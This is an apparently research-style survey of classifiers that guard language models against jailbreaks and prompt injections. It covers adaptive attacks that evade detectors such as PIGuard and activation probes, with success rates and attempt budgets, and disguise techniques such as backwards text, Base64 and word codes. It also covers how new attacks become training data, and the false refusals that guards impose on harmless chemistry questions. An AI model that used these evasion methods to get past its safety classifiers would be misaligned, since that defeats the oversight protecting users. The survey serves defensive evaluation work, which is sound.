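Testing only with AgentDojo's standard attack, which doesn't adapt, would have made PIGuard look perfect. The attack succeeded against Gemini 30% of the time without a detector and never with PIGuard. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so using it on that model could not have distinguished a good detector from a useless one.

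### Attack budgets

The attack on the detectors could make up to 800 attempts per case but usually needed far fewer. The table gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding cases where the attack never succeeded.

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 58 |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 45 |
| Model Armor | 22 | 76 |
| Protect AI Detector | 30 | 81 |
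| PIGuard | 46 | 82 |

Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. For RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues used an attacking model that learned from its results, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. Results within these budgets don't show the most that attackers can achieve. On the 29 scenarios that both the automated search and human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

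Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. An operator also cares how much effort that takes. A defence that made each success take a thousand times more effort would be valuable even if every attack eventually worked. None of these detectors came close. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts with Gemini from 13 to 46, which is a minor obstacle to an automated attacker unless the service watches for repeated flags on one account.

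The 90% figures may not apply directly to classifiers that screen users' requests for dangerous content, because all four detectors faced prompt injections. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, and a classifier could hardly block them without also blocking genuine notes. A request for dangerous chemistry is harder to disguise as innocent without changing its meaning.

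Second, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, and commercial services don't normally reveal such scores. But hiding them is not sufficient protection. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that an automated search using only block decisions had succeeded against deployed classifiers.

### Detectors that use the model's internal signals

Detectors that read the guarded model's activations, like the Gemini probes, don't rely on a small separate model to match its abilities. But an attacker with enough access can optimise against the activations too.

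In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested four such detectors. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it refuses a request. SaP checks whether the state lies inside a region that SaP has learned to treat as safe. HSF applies a small classifier to the model's last layer, and GradSafe uses gradients. Each detector faced an attack designed for it, and the attacker knew everything about both the model and the detector. Zhang and colleagues set every threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

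| Detector | Caught, ordinary attack (Llama 2) | Caught, tailored attack (Llama 2) | Caught, tailored attack (Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK (Zhang and colleagues' own) | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The tailored attacks still worked on the guarded models. By the multiplication formula, 48% to 78% of the attack prompts both jailbroke Llama 2 and evaded detection, depending on which of the four existing detectors was used. For Vicuna, the range was 81% to 92%. With MTK, the rates were 17% for Llama 2 and 13% for Vicuna.

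At each layer of the guarded model, MTK sorts 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, by how similar their internal states are to that of the new prompt. The nearest harmless prompt ranks 1 if it is the most similar of all the reference prompts, and 41 if 40 malicious prompts are more similar. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts to reduce the effect of outliers.

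An ordinary question tends to resemble harmless prompts at every layer of the model. A jailbreak often resembles malicious prompts in some layers and harmless ones in others, because the model processes both the harmful request and the text that disguises it. A separate program, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks. To avoid being flagged, an attacker has to imitate a harmless prompt at every layer, whereas some older detectors check only one or a few.

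That is a plausible reason for MTK to be harder to fool, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't compute a useful gradient from them. Zhang and colleagues optimised three smoother measures instead. A failed attack could therefore mean that the defence was strong or that the substitutes were poor, and the same ambiguity misled evaluators of image defences.

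Their results show a sign of the second problem. With one of the substitutes, giving more weight to evasion raised MTK's detection rate from 75% to 100% and reduced successful jailbreaks to zero at most settings. More weight on evasion should make an attack harder to detect, so this attack was probably optimising the wrong quantity. A better test would be a search that rewrites text using MTK's own score as feedback, like the one Nasr and colleagues used on text classifiers, which would need no gradient.

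One attack in the study lowered the detection rate to 29%, well below the 76%, though few of those prompts still jailbroke the model. The highest estimated share of prompts that both evaded MTK and jailbroke the model was 19%. That is far below the results for the other four detectors, so MTK is probably an improvement. It is unclear whether MTK would resist a determined attacker, especially as Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023.

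### Adaptive tests in other recent papers

Adaptive tests are becoming more common in papers that propose defences, but many are small or use general attack programs. *SelfGrader* (2026) presents a detector based on a language model and tests it against a random search aimed at the guardrail and three programs that generate jailbreaks using feedback from both the guarded model and the guardrail. SelfGrader remained effective in all these tests, while 93% of the prompts from one program passed PromptGuard.

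The PromptGuard result shows that the attack program can defeat a weak detector, but not that it was a serious threat to SelfGrader. All three programs are general tools, and someone who had studied SelfGrader's design might find a weakness that the programs would miss. Tramèr and colleagues found the same shortcoming in image research.

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardrailAgent* that their system detected 93.1% of jailbreaks from the prompt alone when it protected ChatGLM3-6B, an open model. Some attacks in this main test use feedback, but it comes from the guarded model, so an attack can adapt closely to that model without taking the detector into account. When detections in either the prompt or the answer were counted, the system caught every jailbreak from one attack program but only 70% to 77% from another.

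In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign across 420 cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases because running all 420 would have cost too much. With 20 successes in 40 cases, the true rate could be from about 35% to 65%. The 40 cases also came from a subset chosen as vulnerable, which may explain part of the difference.

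Small changes to an attack can matter more than the number of test cases. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

These tests can expose weak defences, but they can't establish that a defence is robust. One successful adaptive attack shows that a defence can fail, even in a small test. How much a failed attack shows depends on how hard the evaluators tried, so a few failed runs of a general program are little evidence of robustness.

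### What an adaptive evaluation must report

An evaluation should state what the attacker knew, what they could see after each attempt, and whether they designed the attack for the defence being tested. It should also include an attacker with more access than users normally have, because the weights or scores could leak.

Only prompts that meet both of the attacker's conditions should count as successes, and someone needs to check these prompts by hand. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't show that it had beaten the defence.

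A graph of successes against attempts is more useful than a single success rate. If the line is still rising when the test ends, the final rate understates what a more patient attacker could achieve. The evaluator should also show that the attack can work, for example by running it against the model with the classifier turned off. They should try more than one kind of attack. If giving evasion more weight in the attack's objective doesn't reduce detection, the attack needs fixing before anyone can draw conclusions from it.

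Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues compare detectors at a 5% false-positive rate, which is 100 times the rate Anthropic reports for its production system, so every detector in their comparison would probably catch fewer attacks in real use.

Evaluations also need results without the classifier, because otherwise it can get credit for refusals the guarded model would have made anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a related error that is harder to notice. A defence's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text the evaluators put into one of its internal inputs. The attack, prompts, defence and judge were the same each time, so a stronger attack would not have revealed the problem. An evaluation therefore has to specify exactly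 what text the defence received.

Finally, developers should release the code, or at least give other researchers enough access to attack the defence. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors they tested, even after contacting the authors, and had to rebuild those detectors to attack them.

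## How new attacks are turned into training data

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked for spam filters, and developers now retrain input classifiers in much the same way. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer adds examples of it to the training data, labels them harmful and retrains the classifier. A single reported prompt is rarely enough, because the classifier may learn to recognise only that prompt. Most of the work is producing many different examples from a few known attacks.

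Suppose a service forbids advice on cleaning wool carpets, and a user gets past its classifier by writing the question backwards ("?teprac loow a naelc I od woH"). If the developer then announces that the classifier blocks the attack, they could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Prompts that would test it |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the reported attack | Other forbidden questions written backwards |
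| It blocks variants of the attack | Questions with each word reversed separately, or written backwards in French |
| It blocks new families of attack | Questions disguised in some other way, such as a code made of ordinary words |

A classifier that blocks every question written backwards may still miss one in which each word is spelled backwards but the word order is unchanged, and it may have no defence against a word code. A high score on the reported attack is therefore weak evidence about variants and almost none about new families. Whether an attack is a variant or a new family is a matter of judgement, so it matters how a study draws the line.

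### From written rules to labelled examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's training pipeline in detail, though it omits some parts for security. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals among its harmful categories, and school chemistry and household products among its harmless ones.

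The harmless list also includes serious wrongdoing unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting, so that the classifier learns to flag only harmful chemistry. Sharma and colleagues sorted the harmless categories into three groups (harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects and harmful subjects outside chemistry) and found that leaving out any one of them made the classifiers perform worse.

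A language model then writes requests and answers for every category. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to help with any request, because an ordinary model would refuse to write much of the harmful material. Another model removes any remaining refusals. Next, a program translates and paraphrases the examples, puts them into known jailbreak styles, and combines these changes. This step, called data augmentation, preserves the examples' meaning, and each altered copy keeps the original's label.

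For the service that forbids carpet advice, the process might produce these examples:

| Step | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request written from a harmful category | How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet? | Harmful |
| Paraphrase | My wool rug has a Merlot stain. What will shift it? | Harmful |
| Translation | Comment enlever du vin rouge d'un tapis en laine ? | Harmful |
| Paraphrase, then translation | Mon tapis en laine a une tache de merlot. Comment l'enlever ? | Harmful |
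| Request written from a harmless category | When did people start weaving wool carpets? | Harmless |

A developer adds a new attack to the pipeline by writing it as a transformation, which the program can then apply to every request and combine with all the older ones. A set of 20 transformations gives 20 versions of each request that use one transformation and 380 that use two different ones, counting each order separately.

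### Attacks written by a model

Automated red teaming adds attacks that no human has written. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to produce new attacks for the synthetic requests. The guarded model responded to many of these attacks, but without answering the original question. An attack that has drifted off its subject is close to a harmless request mislabeled as harmful, and training on these attacks made the classifier worse.

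Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. They also added a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and these questions usually made up less than 2% of the training examples.

This filtered material improved the classifiers that Anthropic used in its bug bounty, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of the later version that they tested automatically. In preliminary experiments for that version, the supposedly harmless questions were too similar to the harmful categories and confused the classifier. The later version's test results are therefore evidence for the written rules and the transformations, but not for automated red teaming.

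The training data also includes ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues built the classifier from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to predict text but not yet to refuse requests. A model that already refuses requests has learned a standard of harm that may not match the classifier's task. For example, it may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the task concerns only chemical weapons.

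The input classifier learns to block ciphers at this stage too. During training, each request comes with an instruction to flag any attempt to teach the guarded model a cipher or a new language, whatever the coded text means, as well as any conversation too garbled to understand.

### Thresholds and the held-out test

After training, Sharma and colleagues chose two thresholds, one for the input classifier and one for a second classifier that reads the answer. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

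- At most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on longer WildChat conversations.
- At most 5% false positives on single messages from WildChat.
- At most 5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that look harmful.

They then tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations that were not in the training data. Each attempt targeted one of ten questions about chemical weapons. They excluded attempts that failed even against a helpful-only model, so that garbled prompts would not inflate the classifiers' success rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95% with both classifiers.

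The share of successful attempts fell from 86% to less than 5%, or fewer than 285 of the 5,681. To count as a success, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, so none was a universal jailbreak.

This test goes beyond the reported attacks to include variants of them, some entirely new jailbreaks, and some jailbreaks designed to get past systems with classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues give only one figure for all of these attempts. If most of them were new combinations or ciphers similar to those in training, the classifiers could reach 95% overall while doing much worse on new families of attacks.

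The 95% figure overstates what an input classifier could do alone, because it also depends on a second classifier that reads the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers reading the answer did better on the held-out attempts than on familiar ones. A new disguise for a request need not make the answer look unfamiliar, and the held-out attempts more often damaged the answer in ways that probably made it look suspicious. The held-out attempts also seem to belong to the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used to choose the thresholds, but choosing only two thresholds allows little overfitting.

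### More data, more transformations, larger classifiers

Sharma and colleagues also varied one factor at a time and measured the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They first trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data. Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. They also had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks when judging requests, as one would expect if the gap arises partly because small classifiers can't read what the guarded model can.

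Training on more of the data improved the classifier substantially, and adding more transformations generally helped too. A plausible reason is that a classifier can memorise what three transformations look like, but with dozens it does better by learning what the requests have in common. The transformation experiment used only a quarter of the training data, so the benefit could be larger or smaller with all of it.

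Given these trends, a developer can improve a classifier without waiting for the next attack by adding training data, adding transformations, or using a larger model. Data and transformations add a one-time cost during training. A larger model raises the cost of every request, which limits how large the classifier can be.

Classifiers also seem to generalize better from attacks than the models they protect. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained guarded models on successful attacks and found that the training did not reliably generalize, for example from ordinary text to program code. This was one of their reasons for building separate classifiers.

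### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Data augmentation applies the same transformations whatever the classifier's current weaknesses are. Adversarial training looks for the disguises that the current classifier handles worst and trains it on those. Researchers write this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

Minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ the maximum over t of loss( C(t(x); θ), y ) ]

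Here x is a request, y is its correct label, and t is a disguise that preserves the request's meaning. C is the classifier, and θ is its weights. The loss is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability p, and is usually −log p. The attacker maximizes the loss by picking the most damaging disguise for each request, and the defender adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum loss.

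Suppose the forbidden wine question has four versions, with invented scores:

| Version | Score before training | Loss | Score after one round | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Backwards | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| In a word code | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

The first round trains the classifier on the backwards version because it has the largest loss, 2.30. After that round, the word code has the largest loss, 1.05, so the second round trains on it. Each later round trains on whichever version then has the largest loss.

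A program can check every version of a prompt when there are only four, but real text can be disguised in too many ways for that, so the program has to search for a damaging disguise and may miss the worst one. If the search is poor, the training loss becomes small while serious weaknesses remain, much as a weak adaptive test can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

This is why adversarial training has a mixed record on language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences of this kind, and all three failed almost completely. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried to stop a model from helping with a single forbidden activity. They found that adversarial training, safety training, and existing input and output classifiers were all inadequate even for that.

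### Disguising harmless requests as well

The formula also applies to harmless requests, for which the most damaging disguise is the one that makes the request look most harmful. If a developer disguises only the harmful examples, the classifier can learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. For example, if every backwards question in the training data is harmful, the classifier can label all backwards questions harmful without making an error on that data.

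*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that avoids using the presence of a disguise as a shortcut for judging whether a prompt is harmful. DARWIN-Guard starts from Qwen3Guard-8B and trains for 20 rounds of 500 examples each. Every round has 250 disguised prompts and 250 plain ones, with 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts in each set. Because the proportion of harmful prompts is the same in both sets, the presence of a disguise doesn't help the model predict the label.

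An attack program, DARWIN-Attack, disguises prompts by combining techniques from a growing collection, and it learns from the guard's verdicts. It makes up to 20 attempts per prompt and stops when the guard gives a wrong verdict. If every attempt fails, the last one goes into the training data. A separate language model then discards any prompt whose task or correct label has changed, and the guard trains on both the disguised and plain versions.

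Individual disguises may still carry some information about whether a prompt is harmful, because the program looks for ways to make harmful prompts seem safe and harmless prompts seem dangerous, and these may be different techniques. The approach also discards potentially useful evidence, because a real request in a cipher is probably more likely to be harmful than a plain one. Anthropic's rule against teaching the model ciphers reflects the opposite position. That makes sense for a classifier that guards against chemical weapons, where a miss could do great harm, but less sense for a general guard model whose users often paste code and encoded files.

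When Qi and colleagues removed the obfuscation from the harmless examples, the classifier caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. A higher true-positive rate in this kind of experiment can therefore come from the classifier flagging odd text more readily rather than interpreting it better.

### What DARWIN-Guard can block

Qwen3Guard blocked 98.2% of the plain prompts in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. But when the attack program, DARWIN-Attack, was allowed up to 60 attempts per request, it got a disguised version past Qwen3Guard for 99.7% of the requests. It needed fewer than three attempts on average. An attempt counted as a success if the guard let the prompt through and a language model judged that the original purpose had survived. Success did not require a guarded model to give a harmful answer.

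After training, DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0% of the harmful prompts in nine public collections, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, its starting point. Some of these collections contain mostly plain requests, so the average is a weak measure of how well it detects disguised ones. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks, the catch rate rose from 80.4% to 95.2%.

Qi and colleagues also trained other versions with the same number of examples, which helps to separate the effects of the method:

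| Source of the training attacks | True-positive rate, nine collections |
|---|---|
| A fixed set, prepared in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks in every round, attacker fixed at 100 techniques | 90.3% |
| New attacks in every round, attacker fixed at 200 techniques | 92.5% |
| A growing attacker that does not learn from the guard's verdicts | 91.7% |
| The full system | 95.0% |

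Preparing new attacks against the current guard raised the rate by about three percentage points compared with using a fixed set of attacks from the same 200 techniques. Letting the attacker develop alongside the guard added another 2.5 points. These differences are modest and seem to come from one training run each, so some of them could be due to chance.

Qi and colleagues tested new attack families more directly than most studies do. They grouped attacks by mechanism rather than wording and kept entire groups out of the training of both the attacker and the guard. They then applied 30 techniques from these groups to 100 harmful requests and removed any prompts that had lost their original purpose. An early version of DARWIN-Guard let 54% of the remaining prompts through, and the final version let 26% through. With a fixed collection of 50 techniques, the final figure was 49%.

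So training on some attack families helps against others, but 26% of the unfamiliar attacks still got past the classifier. The prompts were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

Tests that paired attackers and guards from different stages of training also showed partial protection. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, which suggests that they had not forgotten old attacks. Newer attackers, however, did very well against older guards. One with 150 techniques got past a guard from the 50-technique stage 84% of the time, so a guard soon falls behind once its training stops.

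A model that resists the attacker it trained against may still fail against others. Two earlier systems, MAGIC and LSA, train a guarded model against an attacker that improves at the same time. DARWIN-Attack, which neither had faced, succeeded against their released models 92% to 100% of the time. Qi and colleagues do not report testing DARWIN-Guard against someone else's adaptive attacker.

### Responding after the first sighting

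Training against imagined attacks takes time and still leaves gaps. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose that developers also watch for new jailbreaks and adapt their defences soon after seeing a few examples. The central step is "proliferation", in which a language model turns an observed jailbreak into many similar ones. According to the newsletter *The Vision, Debugged*, the researchers used one of Meta's Llama 3 models to generate 1,000 examples for each attack strategy.

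They compared five ways to use the examples:

- Write text patterns that match the attack and block anything that fits them.
- Fine-tune an input classifier on the attacks and on harmless prompts.
- Train a simple classifier on embeddings of the text.
- Show a guard model the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a request.
- Add a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning the input classifier worked best. According to *Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with Few Examples*, DAIR.AI's summary of the study, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for known attack types and 15 for new variations after the researchers had seen just one example of each strategy. A 60% success rate, for example, would fall to less than 0.25% for known types and to 4% for new variations.

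The difference between the factors of 240 and 15 shows why the reported attack and its variants need separate tests. Both results are impressive for a single example, and Peng and colleagues report only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. But the harder test used variations on attacks the defender had already seen, so neither factor applies to new families of attacks. Proliferation probably has the same limit, since a model asked for more jailbreaks like a given one will mostly produce variants of it.

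Showing examples to a guard model requires no training. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with a prompted classifier and found that more examples generally improved it. But each example lengthens the prompt for every request, and their fine-tuned classifiers did better despite being based on a smaller model.

Rapid response also depends on noticing the attack. If nobody reports or detects a jailbreak, there are no examples to train on, and the classifier stays vulnerable to it. Peng and colleagues name real-time jailbreak detection as a subject for further research. Training on attackers' text is also risky because attackers can plant misleading examples in the training data, as *Rapid Poison* reports.

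### Spotting unfamiliar requests

*AdaptiveGuard* is meant to detect new attacks automatically. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that had replaced a menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model. They first measured how an existing guard, LlamaGuard-8B, handled 100 unsafe prompts in plain language and in three disguised forms.

| Form of the prompt | Blocked by LlamaGuard-8B |
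|---|---|
| Plain language | 72% |
| Split into pieces inside a set of instructions | 50% |
| Embedded in program code | 20% |
| Base64 | 12% |

Every row uses the same requests, so the fall from 72% in plain language to 12% in Base64 comes from the encoding. With 100 prompts, the true rate for Base64 could be between about 7% and 20%, still far below 72%. The plain-language rate depends heavily on which collection of prompts is used. In Young's test, a LlamaGuard model of the same size caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts.

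AdaptiveGuard uses a much smaller model, GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. Besides classifying each prompt as safe or unsafe, it measures how far the prompt lies from the ones it knows. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

Distance = √[ (f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m) ]

Here f is the list of numbers with which the model represents the prompt, and m is the average of such lists for known safe or known unsafe prompts. S describes how much the numbers normally vary, separately and together. The distance accounts for this variation because a large gap is unremarkable in a number that varies widely. Suppose a prompt differs from the average by 3 in a number with a standard deviation of 1, and by 8 in an unrelated number with a standard deviation of 2. These differences are 3 and 4 standard deviations, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

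The guard measures a prompt's distance from the safe average and from the unsafe average, and takes the smaller. If that distance is larger than it is for 99% of ordinary training prompts, the guard flags the prompt as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues disguised 1,050 unsafe prompts with ten techniques, and the guard flagged 992 of them.

The model had seen jailbreaks before the test, so the attacks may not have been entirely unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues trained it to separate ordinary prompts from odd ones, using 17,176 jailbreaks from a public collection, without safe or unsafe labels, as examples of odd text. Like a perplexity filter, the method flags unusual text, so it could miss an attack written in fluent, ordinary English.

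### Updating a small set of weights

Each unfamiliar prompt triggers a small update. Changing all the weights of a model on the basis of a few examples can make it forget what it knew, so Yang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the old weights and learns a small correction:

New weights = old weights + B × A

A typical block of weights in GPT-2 is 768 by 768, or 589,824 numbers. With the setting Yang and colleagues chose, B is 768 by 32 and A is 32 by 768, so together they contain 49,152 numbers, about 8% as many. Each update took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 seconds and 27 gigabytes for LlamaGuard-8B. Updating all the weights blocked the attacks equally well but made the model worse on ordinary prompts.

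Yang and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard and LlamaGuard on one jailbreak at a time and, after each update, tested them on 50 other prompts that used the same technique. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best result, and LlamaGuard needed four. The slowest technique took AdaptiveGuard 38 updates. Jailbreaks that wrap every request in the same text took only a few updates, probably because two examples are enough to learn the wrapper. Base64 and translation into Zulu took longer, since two encoded or translated requests may have little text in common.

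This tests only the reported attack. The 50 test prompts contained new requests in a disguise the guard had just seen, with no variants of that disguise and no new attack families. Yang and colleagues also trained a single guard on all ten techniques in turn, and it blocked 100% of the test prompts for each. But they tested each technique after the updates for that technique, so the result doesn't show whether the guard still blocked the first disguise after training on the tenth.

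The updates also used only jailbreaks, and all the harmless prompts in the tests were in plain language. A guard that had learned to block everything in Zulu would have scored 100% on the Zulu attack without lowering its other scores. A live system would also receive harmless questions from Zulu speakers, and its detector would probably flag many of them as unfamiliar. Someone would have to label these correctly before the guard learned from them, or each update would teach it to block more legitimate users.

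## What retraining does to harmless traffic

Retraining a classifier to stop a new jailbreak may make it block harmless requests it used to let through. At least four changes can cause this, and each needs a different repair.

Suppose someone has got past the carpet service's classifier by writing a question backwards, and the developer has released an update.

| Cause | What changed in the update | Harmless request that the service now blocks |
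|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The developer cut the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 | "How do I wash a wool jumper?", which scores 0.6, as it did before |
| Wider definition | The rules now forbid advice on cleaning any carpet | "How do I clean a nylon carpet?" |
| Learned shortcut | The classifier learned to treat backwards text as a sign of harm | "?yadnuS ti sI" ("Is it Sunday?") |
| Forgetting | Training on the new attack overwrote something the classifier knew | "When did people start weaving wool carpets?" |

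When a retrained classifier flags more harmless traffic, the fix depends on the cause. If the threshold was lowered, raising it again requires no training. If the definition of harmful content was widened, reversing that means rewriting the rules and relabelling the training data. If the classifier learned to rely on a misleading feature, the training data should include harmless examples that contain that feature. If it forgot what it had learned earlier, the training data should include some of the old examples.

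Widening the definition of forbidden content can cause many more users to get refusals without changing the measured false-positive rate. The question about nylon is forbidden under the new rules, so blocking it counts as correct.

A lower threshold can make retraining look more useful than it was. Suppose a classifier blocked 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% before retraining, and 90% at 0.4% afterward. The old classifier might also have blocked 90% if the developer had lowered its threshold until the false-positive rate reached 0.4%, in which case the retraining achieved nothing. Comparing both versions at the same false-positive rate avoids this mistake.

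### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Some loss of accuracy on harmless traffic may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, in a simple setting, making a classifier robust to altered inputs lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful and a classifier can use two kinds of evidence. One is the apparent purpose of a request, which indicates the right verdict 90% of the time and which an attacker can't change without spoiling the request. The other is a set of 101 minor features of wording, each of which indicates the right verdict 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of these features is right about 98% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on them. But nearly every attack will then pass if the attacker imitates harmless wording. A classifier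 that ignores wording resists this attack, but its false-positive rate is 10% instead of 2%.

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variation on the original proof in which the most accurate classifier is right 94.4% of the time on ordinary inputs, while a robust one is right 88.0% of the time, with or without an attack. More training data would not close the gap, because the 94.4% classifier is already the best possible for ordinary inputs and still depends on evidence an attacker can change.

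TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019, treats the trade-off as something the developer can adjust. It starts from an identity:

Error under attack = ordinary error + share of inputs that the classifier judges correctly until someone alters them

If a classifier misjudges 2% of plain requests, and disguising requests can make it misjudge another 30%, its error under attack is 32%. TRADES trains the classifier to reduce its error on plain requests and penalises it when its output changes on an altered input. Giving this penalty more weight makes the classifier's output more stable but usually increases its error on plain requests.

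Some of the accuracy that robust training removes may have been of little use anyway. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out that high accuracy on a fixed test often depends on correlations that hold only in the setting the data came from. Fomin's probes, for example, could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A robust classifier may therefore score lower on the old test without performing worse on new traffic.

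The proof shows that a trade-off can exist but doesn't show that every text classifier faces one. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), an overview, reports that training against attacks may raise accuracy when the training set is small and is likely to lower it when the set is large.

DARWIN-Guard improved on both error rates of Qwen3Guard, the model it started from, so it seems to have avoided the trade-off. It caught more of the harmful prompts and let through at least as many prompts in each of the eight harmless collections that Qi and colleagues tested. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because DARWIN-Guard was also trained on harmless questions that look harmful.

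This may be possible with text because a disguise works only if the guarded model can still recover the request's purpose. The prompt therefore still contains the evidence needed to classify it correctly, and a classifier that is better at interpreting text can use that evidence. In the example above, such a classifier would identify the purpose correctly more than 90% of the time. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness and found that the larger ones generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions, which supports this explanation.

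### Three refusal figures from Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues give three figures for how their classifiers affect traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The figures come from different systems and don't all measure the same thing.

| System | What the rules covered | Result on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype used in the 2024 bug bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic refused |
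| Improved method | The same rules | False-positive rate of about 1.74% |
| Improved method | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

Sharma and colleagues prioritised robustness when they designed the prototype and set its thresholds, and they call its 44% refusal rate impractically high. Under the same rules, the improved method cut that rate to about one twenty-fifth. It also let fewer attacks succeed on a sample of prompts from the bug bounty. Robustness therefore did not require most of the prototype's refusals. The attack comparison somewhat favours the newer system, since the participants had written their prompts to beat the prototype.

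Between the two versions, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds, added training data and transformations, and switched to a smaller underlying model, so these figures don't show which change helped most. The prototype's strict thresholds probably account for part of the 44%, but the team did not publish a test that changes only the thresholds.

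The rise of 0.38 points comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true rise could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This rise can't be read as a further improvement on the 1.74%, because rules about chemical weapons alone cover fewer subjects and the 0.38 counts only refusals beyond those of the unguarded model. All three figures are Anthropic's own, from traffic that outside researchers can't examine.

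### The cost for people who ask about chemistry

An average over all traffic doesn't show how unevenly the mistakes are distributed. Most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry, so a classifier for chemical weapons is unlikely to block them. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry.

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
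|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

The extra refusals were about nine times as frequent in the chemistry conversations as in general traffic, though the two samples come from different services. If blocks were independent, a student who started 20 such chemistry conversations would have an even chance of being blocked at least once.

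The difference between 1.50% and 26.05% is harder to explain. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate to the classifier's limited understanding of technical material, and their result for larger classifiers supports this. Advanced questions may also be closer to the forbidden subjects, which would leave less room for error even for a classifier that understood them well.

The harmless categories in the classifier's written rules also matter. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from these categories but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text, the classifier became less robust. They had set the thresholds to limit refusals. With a fixed threshold, the omission would presumably have caused extra false positives instead, but the test doesn't give a rate for them.

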